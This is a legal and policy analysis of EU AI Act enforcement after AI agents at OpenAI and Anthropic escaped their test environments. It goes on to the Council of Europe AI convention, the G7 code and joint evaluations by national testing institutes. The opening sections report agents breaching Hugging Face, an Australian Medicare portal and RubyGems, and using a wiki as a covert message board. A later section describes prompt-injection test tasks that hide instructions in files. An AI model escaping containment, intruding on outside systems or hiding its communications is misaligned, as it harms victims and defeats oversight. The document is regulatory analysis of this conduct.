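OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office worked at first from documents the two companies had disclosed voluntarily. Neither Bot Mutiny nor Faisal mentions a formal incident report about Hugging Face. OpenAI may have warned the Commission in confidence, but the public accounts suggest that officials learned of the breach from the public disclosure.

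The Commission did receive a formal report about another incident. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later, the Commission told Reuters that OpenAI had filed an incident report, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. The date matters because Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the wiki for weeks.

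OpenAI did not report an earlier incident, in which its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, the public library of code packages for the Ruby programming language. After researchers published an account on 11 September, the Commission admitted that it had received no report. Soares says the Act required one, although this depends on whether the Act covers models in testing.

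### More than 30 letters

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" but were more complicated than the title suggests. News of the requests came out around 1 September, and Regnier said they followed two tracks.

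The first track concerned safety and security. The Commission asked how providers secure their models, whether they let independent outsiders test the models, and how they monitor them after release. Providers in the systemic-risk tier also had to answer questions about their duties under Article 55. The second track concerned copyright and transparency. The Commission separately pressed providers that had not published a summary of their training data, which had by then been required for new models for a year.

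More than 30 providers received a request, mostly companies that had no informal contact with the AI Office. Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen explained in an interview that the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some developers, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received one, only that it was in contact with both.

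So the two companies with the most serious known incidents may have been among those the Commission questioned least formally at first. A company that gives a false answer to a formal request risks a fine, but the Act does not clearly impose one for a false statement in an informal dialogue.

### From the threat of a recall to follow-up questions

Regnier was blunter at the Commission's press briefing on 11 September. Asked about OpenAI's agents, he said it was "high time" for providers to get their house in order, and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. Cornelißen points out that the Commission had not publicly mentioned a recall in connection with actual incidents before.

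A recall would have been an odd remedy because the models escaped during tests, and taking a released model away from European customers does not stop a company from testing another one in California. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could simply say it had fixed the problem or switched to a different model. He thinks regulators should say which safeguards they could demand to prevent the next incident, such as cutting a model off from the internet until its provider has solved the safety problem.

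ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was already testing some of the companies' models, and by 10 September it had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But ENISA does not enforce the AI Act, and nothing suggests its tests were an evaluation under Article 92, which could lead to an order.

The formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic became public in October. According to the European Commission, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, how well people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that Virkkunen told the panel the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The experts warned her that many incidents may go unreported.

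Virkkunen mentioned the requests again in Dublin on 14 October without naming any company. The same day, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office had judged the documents they provided voluntarily insufficient. Faisal dates the Office's requests to 14 October, but that may only be when they became public. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, reportedly sent both companies its own demands for documents that day.

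Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for more information. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

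The Commission took about four months to open its first case under the Digital Services Act, so its pace under the AI Act is not especially slow. A case opened against OpenAI or Anthropic in December or January would come four to five months after its AI Act powers started. But so far the Commission has used only the mildest of those powers, the information request. Risto Uuk wrote in September that such requests "are not enough to enforce the AI Act".

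### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

Everything stronger than a question depends on this. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing, and that its authors never imagined agents escaping from tests. The Commission argues that it can act in some circumstances. The two sides rely mainly on these texts:

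| Text | Content | Whom it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(8) | The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model is "placed on the market or put into service" | Companies |
| Article 2(8), last sentence | The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions" | Commission, perhaps |
| Article 3(63) | The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release | Companies |
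| Article 55 | Providers in the top tier must assess systemic risks, including those from development | Commission |
| Recital 97 | Model duties start at release, but a provider's own model counts as released once it is part of a system the provider puts into service | Both |
| Commission guidelines | A model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run | Commission |

The Commission told Soares that the duties apply across this whole lifecycle, until the provider retires the model. That fits Article 55 and makes practical sense, because a company that first considered the risks on release day would be too late. But the lifecycle approach does not by itself extend the duties to a model that nobody plans to release. OpenAI's internal research model, which had the largest confirmed part in the Hugging Face breach, may be such a model.

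The Commission also relies on the escape itself. An official told Euronews anonymously that the Commission "won't enforce in the testing phase", but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison is a good reason to have such a rule, but the rule is harder to find in the Act. The exclusion described in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* depends on what the company is doing and when, not on the effects on others. The Commission could put the escape outside the exclusion by saying that an agent running code on a stranger's servers is no longer part of a test. But it would still have to show that the model was on the market, and breaking into a company does not supply that company with a product.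 Scannell calls it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaping agent has been put into service.

The sentence on real-world testing is of limited help. Article 3 defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system outside the laboratory to gather data, which means a planned trial, and OpenAI had planned to keep its test inside the laboratory. However, the sentence does suggest that lawmakers were willing to exempt tests because they expected them to stay in the laboratory, and the Court of Justice gives weight to a law's purpose as well as its wording.

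Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, explains how the Act's duties for general-purpose models could apply without an escape. Developers often use their best models in-house before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. A model used this way is normally part of a larger system with tools and permissions. If using that system in-house counts as putting it into service, then under Recital 97 the model inside it counts as placed on the market, and its provider has those duties.

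Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads this narrowly, because another recital treats product-oriented research separately. He borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law, where scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and on a small scale. A model that helps build a company's next product would probably not qualify for the exemption. He also points out that excluding models used in-house would be strange, because the Act would then cover weaker systems and miss the most capable ones.

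OpenAI could object that its engineers use the model in San Francisco, while the Act's definition of putting into service refers to a provider's own use "in the Union". It could also object that the step from system to model rests on a recital, which courts use to interpret a law's articles but not to override them. Pistillo accepts that even if he is right on both points, Article 2(8) probably still protects testing that takes place before any use, inside or outside the company. The Hugging Face case could then depend on whether OpenAI's staff were already using the research model for ordinary work in July.

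The Anthropic case may be easier for the Commission. Faisal describes only one of the three models as unreleased. If Anthropic was already offering Opus 4.7 or Mythos 5 in the EU when the tests took place, the exclusion for testing before release would not apply to tests of that model. The Commission could then ask whether Anthropic had properly assessed and reduced the model's risks, without needing a new theory about escapes.

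The RubyGems and Hugging Face incidents happened before the Commission gained the power to fine providers on 2 August, so a company could argue that a fine for a containment failure in July would be retroactive. The Commission would have a stronger case for fining failings that continued after that date, such as not reporting an incident or not revising a risk assessment.

The argument for the exclusion looks stronger than the Commission's position for a model that has never left the company, and weaker for one already on sale. The Commission can ask questions without settling this, and neither company appears to have refused to answer. It would have to settle it before imposing a fine, and a fine would probably bring the dispute before the Court of Justice. It could instead accept binding commitments from both companies and close the cases. That would be quicker, but other governments would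 still not know what the Act covers.

### A promise to warn other countries

In a similar incident in June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

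If the EU had promised Australia in the spring of 2026 to pass on every serious incident reported to the AI Office, the promise would probably have made no difference. OpenAI had not reported the RubyGems incident in May, so there is little reason to think it would have reported a breach of a portal in Australia. It could have argued that its model was still in testing, if it was, or that the breach was not Europe's concern. Article 55 sets no geographical limit on incident reports, but the Act defines systemic risk by its effects on the EU market.

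Australia, which has no equivalent of the AI Act, learned of the Medicare breach after about three months. The EU had a reporting duty in force but took about four months to learn of the RubyGems incident, and it heard from researchers. These are only two cases, both from before the Commission could fine anyone. OpenAI did file a report about the Graz wiki after the Commission's powers had started, though perhaps late. The Act helps the EU mainly after an incident, when the Commission can put the same questions to every provider and fine those that answer falsely.

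The Commission could make a narrower promise that it would be able to keep. It could promise to tell a partner government, within a fixed number of days, whenever it learned that an AI model had entered a computer system in that country without permission. The promise would apply even if the model was not on the market or the company had not met its duty to report, and whether the Commission heard from the company, a newspaper, a whistleblower or the victim.

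The Commission would also have to ask which other countries had victims, so that it knew whom to warn. Its November questions asked where the incidents had affected the EU. It could justify the added question as part of judging how serious an incident was. OpenAI must already know much of the answer, since it has contacted more than 100 organisations.

Confidentiality is a smaller obstacle for warnings than for test results or model documentation, because a warning needs only the name of the affected organisation, the date and roughly what happened. Article 78 lets the Commission exchange more sensitive, confidential information with foreign regulators once the two sides have an arrangement that protects it. Australia could ask for such an arrangement now, before the Court of Justice decides whether the Act covers a model in testing.

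## The Council of Europe convention on AI

An arrangement with Australia would be new, but the EU has already ratified one treaty on AI, usually known as the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe drew up the convention. It is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, including all 27 EU countries, and is separate from both the EU and the Council of the EU.

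The convention on AI that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature requires each party to keep activities throughout the life of AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a party must "address risks and impacts" but can choose how. As a framework convention, it sets general principles and leaves the detail to each party's own law and to later agreements.

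### Who has joined

Negotiations ran from June 2022 to March 2024, and the Commission represented the EU. China did not take part, but according to the convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), eleven other non-member states did, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Australia.

The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the convention in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. The European Parliament consented on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to its *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. In the same month, Parliament voted by a larger majority to postpone the AI Act's high-risk rules, which protect many of the rights the convention covers. The Council of the EU approved the convention on 21 April, and the EU ratified it in Chișinău on 15 May (Council of Europe,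 2026).

The convention is not yet in force. The Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*) listed 21 signatories in October 2026, of which only the EU had ratified it. The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three by members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts only towards the five.

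EU countries cannot supply the missing ratifications, because only the EU itself is joining. That leaves the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU, 15 of which have signed, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. If three of these 15 and one other signatory ratified by 20 January 2027, the convention would take effect on 1 May 2027.

Until then, the EU has agreed to be bound but does not owe the duties to any other party. Under international law, though, a government that has ratified a treaty should not undermine its purpose while it waits for the others.

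### How the AI Act gave the EU the power to join

Unlike a state, the EU needs a legal basis for each treaty it concludes. For the Council of Europe convention, it relied on the ERTA principle, which comes from a dispute over a treaty on lorry drivers' working hours.

In 1969 the European Community, the EU's predecessor, adopted a regulation on how long drivers may work and when they must rest. Its six member states were also negotiating an agreement on the same subject with other European countries, the European Road Transport Agreement (ERTA). In March 1970 the six governments agreed to conclude it themselves, and the Commission took the Council to court. On 31 March 1971 the Court of Justice ruled that once the Community has adopted common rules, member states may no longer make agreements with other countries that affect those rules, whether they act separately or together. Otherwise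 governments could change Community law by signing treaties with other countries. The Commission still lost, because the Court accepted that changing negotiators so late in the talks could have endangered the agreement.

The ERTA principle now appears in two articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). Article 216 lists the situations in which the EU may conclude an international agreement:

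- the EU's founding treaties provide for it;
- the agreement is necessary to achieve one of the objectives in those treaties;
- a binding EU act provides for it;
- the agreement is likely to affect common rules or alter their scope.

Article 3(2) sets out when only the EU, and not its member states, has this power. It too includes agreements that may affect common rules or alter their scope. Existing common EU rules can therefore both give the EU the power to conclude a treaty and take that power away from member states such as France or Poland.

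Under the Court of Justice's later case law, the EU has exclusive power to conclude a treaty if EU law already covers the treaty's subject to a large extent, even if the treaty does not contradict EU rules. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) applied this test to the convention. It found that the convention and the AI Act share a definition of an AI system, taken from the OECD, and have similar exclusions and many of the same duties on transparency, risk management and oversight. It concluded that the EU had exclusive power and that no member state should join alongside it.

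*Green Network* (2014), one of the judgments the Commission cites, shows how far the principle reaches. An Italian company wanted Italy to treat electricity it had imported from Switzerland as renewable, on the basis of an agreement between an Italian and a Swiss body. The Court held that Italy could not settle such matters by agreement with Switzerland, because an EU directive already covered proof that electricity came from renewable sources. By the same logic, Italy could probably not agree with Switzerland to accept Swiss safety tests of general-purpose models in place of the AI Act's requirements.

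The AI Act fully harmonises its field, which generally prevents member states from setting stricter or looser rules. In 1993 the Court advised that a treaty setting minimum standards does not affect EU rules that are also only minimum standards, because a country can comply with both by following the stricter one. The convention also sets minimum standards, but the AI Act mostly prevents member states from going further.

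The Commission's comparison somewhat overstates the overlap between the convention and the AI Act. Both cover private companies partly because the EU chose to apply the convention to companies in full, which the convention did not require. The convention also deals with elections, courts and remedies for victims, which the AI Act covers only in part. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) fills this gap by adding EU laws on discrimination, personal data, political advertising and defective products to the list of common rules. With these laws included, the case for exclusive power is fairly strong.

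This argument would be stronger still for a treaty about general-purpose models alone. The rules for these models are the same in every member state and the Commission enforces them itself, so a treaty requiring providers to report serious incidents would fall almost entirely within them. A treaty capping the size of training runs would be harder to justify on this ground, because the AI Act has no cap and largely leaves out development before release. For that treaty, the EU would have to rely on another part of Article 216 or bring in the member states.

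Article 218 of the TFEU sets the procedure for EU treaties. The Council of the EU authorises negotiations, the Commission normally conducts them, and the Council approves signature. The European Parliament must then consent if the treaty covers a field in which it helps to make the law, as the AI convention does. Finally, the Council concludes the treaty, usually by qualified majority, which means at least 55 percent of member states representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. No government had a veto over the convention, and no national parliament had to ratify it.

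### Why national security would bring in the member states

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The ERTA principle cannot change this because it applies only where the EU has common rules. The AI Act excludes systems and models that serve only national security, defence or military purposes.

Under Article 3 of the convention, parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence, because the Council of Europe's statute excludes it. The Council of the European Union nevertheless added an instruction that the Commission should not discuss AI for national security at meetings of the parties.

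If a treaty did regulate such activities, the EU could make commitments only within its own powers, so the member states would also have to join, making it a "mixed agreement". Each country then ratifies under its own constitution, often with a vote in parliament, so one reluctant parliament can delay the whole agreement. The EU and Canada signed a mixed trade agreement in 2016, and eight years later several member states had still not ratified it. Most of it has applied provisionally since 2017, but the EU can provisionally apply only the parts of an agreement that fall within its own powers.

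A risk can fall within the EU's powers even if it also concerns security services. The AI Act already requires some companies to assess whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon. In October 2020 the Court of Justice held that EU law applies when governments require telephone and internet companies to keep or hand over customers' data for national security purposes, because the duty falls on the companies. Whether the EU can make a commitment therefore depends mostly on who has to act. The EU could promise that a French developer will report the theft of its model, but France would have to make any promise about a model its defence ministry trains, or about sharing what its intelligence services know about the thieves.

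### What the Council decision commits the EU to

Under Article 3 of the Council decision, the EU will implement the convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and, where applicable, other EU law. Member states therefore cannot pass separate laws to implement it, and the EU does not plan to write a new law. Other parties will get whatever protection the AI Act provides at the time.

Ten weeks after ratification, the EU's Digital Omnibus took effect and weakened that protection in the short term by postponing the high-risk rules. The postponement did not breach the convention, which was not in force and sets no dates for domestic rules. But a Norwegian official who read the AI Act in May 2026 to learn what the EU was promising would have expected most of the high-risk rules to apply that August.

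The decision also approved two declarations for the EU to submit with its ratification. One specifies that the convention applies in the territories where the EU treaties apply. The other sets out how the EU will apply the convention to private companies, a choice every party must declare. A party can apply the convention's main chapters to companies in full or take "other appropriate measures". The EU and Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. According to the explanatory report, "other appropriate measures" may include voluntary ones, so a party could rely on a voluntary code of conduct for its companies.

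The EU's choice is the more demanding one, and it is where the AI Act's enforcement matters most, because the Commission can fine companies, whereas a government relying on a voluntary code could only criticise them. However, the declaration covers companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU and does not mention developing them, so it would be hard to apply to a company that trained a model in Paris and sold it only in Brazil. The convention also lets parties amend such declarations at any time, so the EU could later move to the weaker option by notifying the Secretary General of the Council of Europe, without asking the other parties.

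Much of the decision's preamble concerns the EU's influence over the convention. Once the convention is in force, a Conference of the Parties will discuss how to interpret and apply it, and the EU wants 27 votes, one for each member state. With the minimum of five parties, the EU would cast 27 of 31 votes. If all 20 other signatories ratified, it would still have 27 of 47. The other parties have good reason to object, and any of them could block the arrangement because the Conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus.

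If the EU does not get 27 votes, the Commission is to propose that the member states join alongside the EU. The EU can authorise them to do so even where it has exclusive power. But this would require the national ratifications that the EU has avoided so far. The national governments also secured a place for one representative each in the EU's delegation, and they made clear that the EU will have to reassess who has the power to join any future AI treaty. A partner that wants to negotiate on frontier models therefore cannot assume from this case that the EU would sign alone.

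### EU rules between EU countries

Article 27(2) of the convention is a disconnection clause, which requires parties that are EU members to apply EU rules in their dealings with one another. It prevents two sets of rules from competing inside the EU. It also applies to other countries that follow the same EU rules, such as those in the EU's internal market.

If Germany and France had both joined the convention and Germany thought French police were misusing an AI system, Germany would have to rely on the AI Act and other EU law. Japan, if it had ratified, could still raise the case under the convention, because the clause does not reduce what EU countries owe to the other parties. The clause also must not defeat the convention's purpose.

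The clause has little practical effect while the EU is joining alone, since no member state is a party. It would matter if the dispute over votes led the member states to join too. The clause also makes the treaty easier for the EU to accept, because an AI Act rule that differs from the convention's wording can still govern relations inside the EU.

### The convention's duties beside the model rules

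The convention covers AI systems and never mentions general-purpose models, so it applies to a model mainly through the chatbot or other product that contains it. The table compares the convention's main duties with the closest rules for model providers in the AI Act.

| Convention | Closest rule for models in the AI Act | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Article 8: adequate transparency and oversight | Article 53: documentation and a public summary of training data | The Act is far more specific |
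| Article 9: accountability for harm to rights | Articles 93 and 101: orders and fines | The Act penalises the provider but does not compensate the victim |
| Article 12: measures to promote reliability | Article 55: evaluation and cybersecurity | The Act is stricter, but only for the systemic-risk tier |
| Article 14: affected people can complain to an authority | Article 89: businesses that build on a model can complain to the AI Office | The convention covers more people |
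| Article 16: assess and reduce risks to rights and democracy, with testing "where appropriate" | Article 55: assess and reduce systemic risks | The Act covers more kinds of risk but fewer models |
| Article 16(4): consider bans on some uses | Article 93: the Commission can withdraw a model from the market | The convention leaves each party to decide what to ban |
| Article 25: exchange information about risks | Article 78: the Commission may share confidential information under an arrangement | The convention creates a duty, but only "as appropriate" |
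| Article 26: independent oversight with enough powers, expertise and resources | The AI Office's powers and staff | The convention asks for independence as well as resources |

On most points, the EU was already doing at least as much as the convention requires. The EU's copyright duties, two-week notification rule and computing threshold have no counterpart in the convention.

Complaints are a partial exception. Someone whom a chatbot falsely describes as a criminal cannot complain under Article 89, which is for businesses. They could complain to a national authority, but the AI Office now supervises many chatbots itself. They could also complain to a data protection authority, and the EU would probably cite this option, since its declaration allows for other EU laws to help implement the convention.

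The convention could also embarrass the EU on oversight. The AI Office belongs to the Commission, which also promotes the European AI industry. The explanatory report allows oversight from within a government as long as the supervisors have sufficient distance from the people they oversee, so the arrangement is probably acceptable. It is less clear that the 72 people in the two teams most involved with general-purpose models amount to the "necessary" resources. Another party to the convention could raise this under Article 26, but not under the AI Act.

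### Tests that go wrong

The convention may also cover more testing than the AI Act, a subject lawyers have argued about since AI agents escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Act's exclusion for testing before release depends on what the company is doing and when. Article 3(3) of the convention also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless they are tested in a way that has "the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law".

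An agent that breaks into a health insurance portal during a test, as one of OpenAI's did in Australia, could plausibly meet that condition because patients have a right to privacy. An escape that reached only a company's source code would be harder to describe as a human rights matter, however serious it was for security. The Commission's 2025 proposal mentioned this exception but still treated the scope of the two texts as aligned. It was written before the incidents, when the difference seemed to have little practical importance.

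Once the convention is in force, the Commission could cite it in court. Where the wording allows, EU judges interpret EU laws in line with treaties the EU has joined, and the Council decision names the AI Act as the main law that implements the convention. The Commission could therefore argue that if the AI Act did not apply to a test that violated people's privacy, the EU would lack some of the law it needs to meet its obligations.

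OpenAI would have good replies. The convention gives duties to governments and does not regulate companies directly. The EU's declaration does not mention development, and data protection law or criminal law on hacking might be enough to keep the promise. A judge also cannot use a treaty to override the clear words of a regulation. The argument would support the Commission's position without settling the dispute, and it is unavailable until four more signatories ratify the convention.

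### Did the law make the promise possible?

The convention is the best evidence so far that a domestic AI law helps the EU make international commitments. The EU went from signature to ratification in 20 months, without new legislation or 27 national ratifications. None of the other signatories had ratified by October 2026. The EU's power to join without its member states also rested mainly on the AI Act. Without the Act, the Commission would have had to base its argument on laws on data protection, discrimination and other subjects, and the member states would probably have had to join as well.

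But only the EU needed the AI Act's common rules before it could conclude the convention. The United Kingdom and Japan are states, so they can conclude treaties without such rules, and they do not need an AI law to comply with this one. The explanatory report, which is not an authoritative interpretation, emphasises that the convention creates no new human rights and that parties may rely on measures they already have. The absence of an AI Act therefore cannot explain why other signatories have been slow, and comparing them with the EU gives little evidence of whether a law makes a government more willing to commit itself.

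The explanatory report also lists the AI Act among the texts the negotiators took into account, and the clause on EU rules was plainly written for the EU. *Council of Europe AI Convention* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that when Parliament's committees recommended joining, they regarded the convention as compatible with the AI Act and no threat to the EU's stricter rules. A treaty that fits existing EU law is easier to join, so joining this one is weaker evidence that the EU would accept a demanding one.

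The convention sets almost no requirements for frontier models that a government could check. It has no computing or capability threshold, no required safety test and no deadline for reporting incidents, and it does not mention biological weapons or loss of control. Its preamble encourages parties to consider wider risks, including to human health, but does not require them to. The preamble also allows for further agreements on specific issues, so the parties could add a protocol on frontier models. China could join only if the existing parties agreed unanimously to invite it, and military systems would still be excluded. Governments that want firm limits have mostly turned to proposals for a separate treaty.

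The convention also binds the EU less tightly than other treaties can. If Norway, as a party, thought that the AI Office was neglecting its work, Norway could seek a negotiated settlement or raise the matter in the Conference of the Parties. The Conference could recommend a change, which the EU would have to consider in good faith but would not have to follow. A court would decide the dispute only if both sides agreed to go to one. A party can also leave at any time, and its departure takes effect within about four months, compared with a year for the EU's withdrawal from the Energy Charter Treaty.

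The reporting duty is the most useful part of the convention for a government that wants proof of compliance. Each party must report within two years of joining, and then periodically, on what it has done to apply the convention to public authorities and private companies. The Conference has yet to decide what the reports must contain. The EU could propose that every party state how many AI models its authorities tested that year, how many serious incidents companies reported to them, and what penalties they imposed. The AI Office should have all three figures for general-purpose models, and publishing them would not require the EU to reveal company secrets.

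## The G7 code of conduct and the network of AI testing institutes

The Council of Europe convention will bind its parties once it takes effect, but it has little to do with frontier models. Two of the EU's political commitments, which have no legal force, deal with these models more directly. One is a code of conduct that the EU endorsed as a participant in the G7, and the other is its membership of a network of government institutes that test AI.

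### The Hiroshima code

The G7 code of conduct dates from 30 October 2023, when Japan held the G7 presidency and the EU did not yet have an AI law (European Commission, *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems*, 2023).

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* sets out 11 actions for companies and other developers. Governments "call on" developers to follow them, so a developer that ignored the code would not put any government in breach of a commitment. The governments themselves promise little beyond keeping the text up to date and working with the OECD, an economic organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, on ways to monitor the code. Each jurisdiction may apply the actions in its own way.

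The code also draws heavily on American voluntary commitments. Inflection, an AI company that supported the code, wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct for developing advanced AI* that the code built on promises companies had made at the White House in July 2023 and extended them beyond the United States.

The code's first and longest action says developers should test for risks such as help with biological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, interference with critical infrastructure and models that copy themselves. They should test at several points in a system's life, above all before release, and "in secure environments". Since the code covers development as well as use, it plainly applied to the tests in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents got into other organisations' computers, while lawyers still disagree about whether the AI Act did. But a G7 government that complained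 to OpenAI under the code could have cited the text but not enforced it.

### Who reports to the OECD

In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor how organisations apply the code (G7, *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process reporting*, 2024). The resulting scheme opened on 7 February 2025. Organisations answer questions about how their practices compare with the code, and the OECD publishes the answers on its website.

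Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI pledged to take part in the first round of reporting on the G7 code of conduct, along with Japanese companies including Fujitsu, NEC and SoftBank, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. Nineteen organisations took part in that round, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. Perset and Fialho Esposito later analysed 20 reports for the OECD, including their content on identifying and managing risks.

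On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched a simpler version for smaller firms and for companies that use AI rather than develop it. More than 50 companies have pledged to complete it (OECD, 2026). They can report at any time, and reports that arrived by 1 September feed into the next review.

These reports are public, so a Japanese official can read them. But the OECD does not certify them, and CADE notes that a listing is not an endorsement. UDLAP, a Mexican university, summarises recommendations to make the reports easier to compare and to have them show what companies have done as well as what they plan to do. A scheme for thousands of small firms will probably make comparison harder, and for frontier models a few detailed reports would be more useful.

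### Which actions have EU law behind them

The table compares the 11 actions with the EU's Code of Practice and the law. "Top tier" means models with systemic risk.

| Hiroshima action | Code of Practice | EU law |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assess and reduce risks throughout development and use | Commitments 2 to 5 | Article 55, top tier |
| 2. Find weaknesses and misuse after release | Commitments 3 and 9 | Article 55, top tier |
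| 3. Publish reports on abilities, limits and test results | A report to the AI Office, with some published summaries | Only a public summary of training data (Article 53) |
| 4. Share information and report incidents | Reports to the AI Office within fixed times | Article 55, top tier, for reports to the AI Office |
| 5. Adopt and disclose risk policies | A framework for the AI Office | Article 55, top tier, with no duty to publish |
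| 6. Invest in security | Commitment 6 | Article 55, top tier |
| 7. Mark AI-generated content | No commitment | Article 50, for AI systems |
| 8. Put safety research first | No commitment | None |
| 9. Work on global challenges such as climate | No commitment | None |
| 10. Help develop technical standards | No commitment | None |
| 11. Protect personal data and intellectual property | Copyright chapter | Article 53 and data protection law |

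Eight of the G7 code's eleven actions have some basis in law, and the other three would be hard to enforce anywhere. Part of the legal basis, Article 50 of the AI Act, is outside the chapter on general-purpose models. As Smuha explains, it requires companies to clearly mark synthetic images, audio, video and text as artificially generated.

The voluntary G7 code is stricter than the AI Act on publication. Under action 3, developers should publish details of their safety evaluations and the results of adversarial tests for every significant release. Under the Act, the fuller evidence goes to the AI Office in confidence. A foreign government may therefore learn more from a conscientious company's voluntary reports than from anything the EU can share. The Act is more useful against a company that would rather not report. Meta, for example, refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice but still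 has the duties in Article 55 for any general-purpose model with systemic risk.

### The network and the AI Office's seat

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes started in November 2024. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The AI Office represents the EU, and France takes part separately through its national institute.

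In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), dropping the word "safety". The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the change as a new focus on the science of evaluation. The UK coordinates the network, according to the British technology department's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The United States remains a member, and NIST (2026), the American standards agency, wrote that its AI centre would use the discussions to advocate for American interests.

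In practice, the members have committed only to taking part. They have not publicly promised one another to test any particular model or to reveal what they find.

### What the joint tests found

The network has published three joint tests, which the institutes ran to find out whether they would get the same results when testing the same thing.

The November 2024 pilot used one open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and two testing platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect. A second test in February 2025 measured how well two open models followed safety rules in ten languages. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI model scoring the answers disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers and 15 percent of the Telugu ones.

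The third test, in July 2025, is the newest. It covered agents, and the United States did not take part. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, describe the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which Singapore led. The testers put together about 160 tasks and translated them from English into eight other languages. The tasks were of three kinds:

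- The user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport. The agent passes only if it refuses outright.
- The user asks for something harmless, but a file the agent opens contains a hidden instruction, for instance to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passes if the hidden instruction fails, and it fails if it refuses the harmless task.
- The request is harmless but vague or risky, such as posting a list of tweets of which one contains a password. The agent should ask, or leave out the password.

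Two unnamed models acted as agents, using simulated tools that could do no real damage. Two other models judged them, and human reviewers then checked the judgments.

The agents did badly, with a pass rate of about 40 percent in English according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The better agent reached about 57 percent in its best language and the other about 35 percent. The best scores in the earlier test of conversation were around 99 percent, but the two exercises used different models and subjects, so their results are only roughly comparable. The judges disagreed with the human reviewers in about 23 and 28 percent of cases, and were too lenient in most languages.

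The AI Office contributed mainly to the cybersecurity part, which the UK led. British, European and Australian testers ran two sets of hacking tasks on two open models, first with identical settings and then with varied ones. One model did worse as the testers increased the randomness of its output, while the other's results hardly changed. When the testers doubled the amount of text an agent could process before it had to stop, it solved almost no extra tasks. The agents also ran into faults in the test machines on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed, so the results may understate what the models could do.

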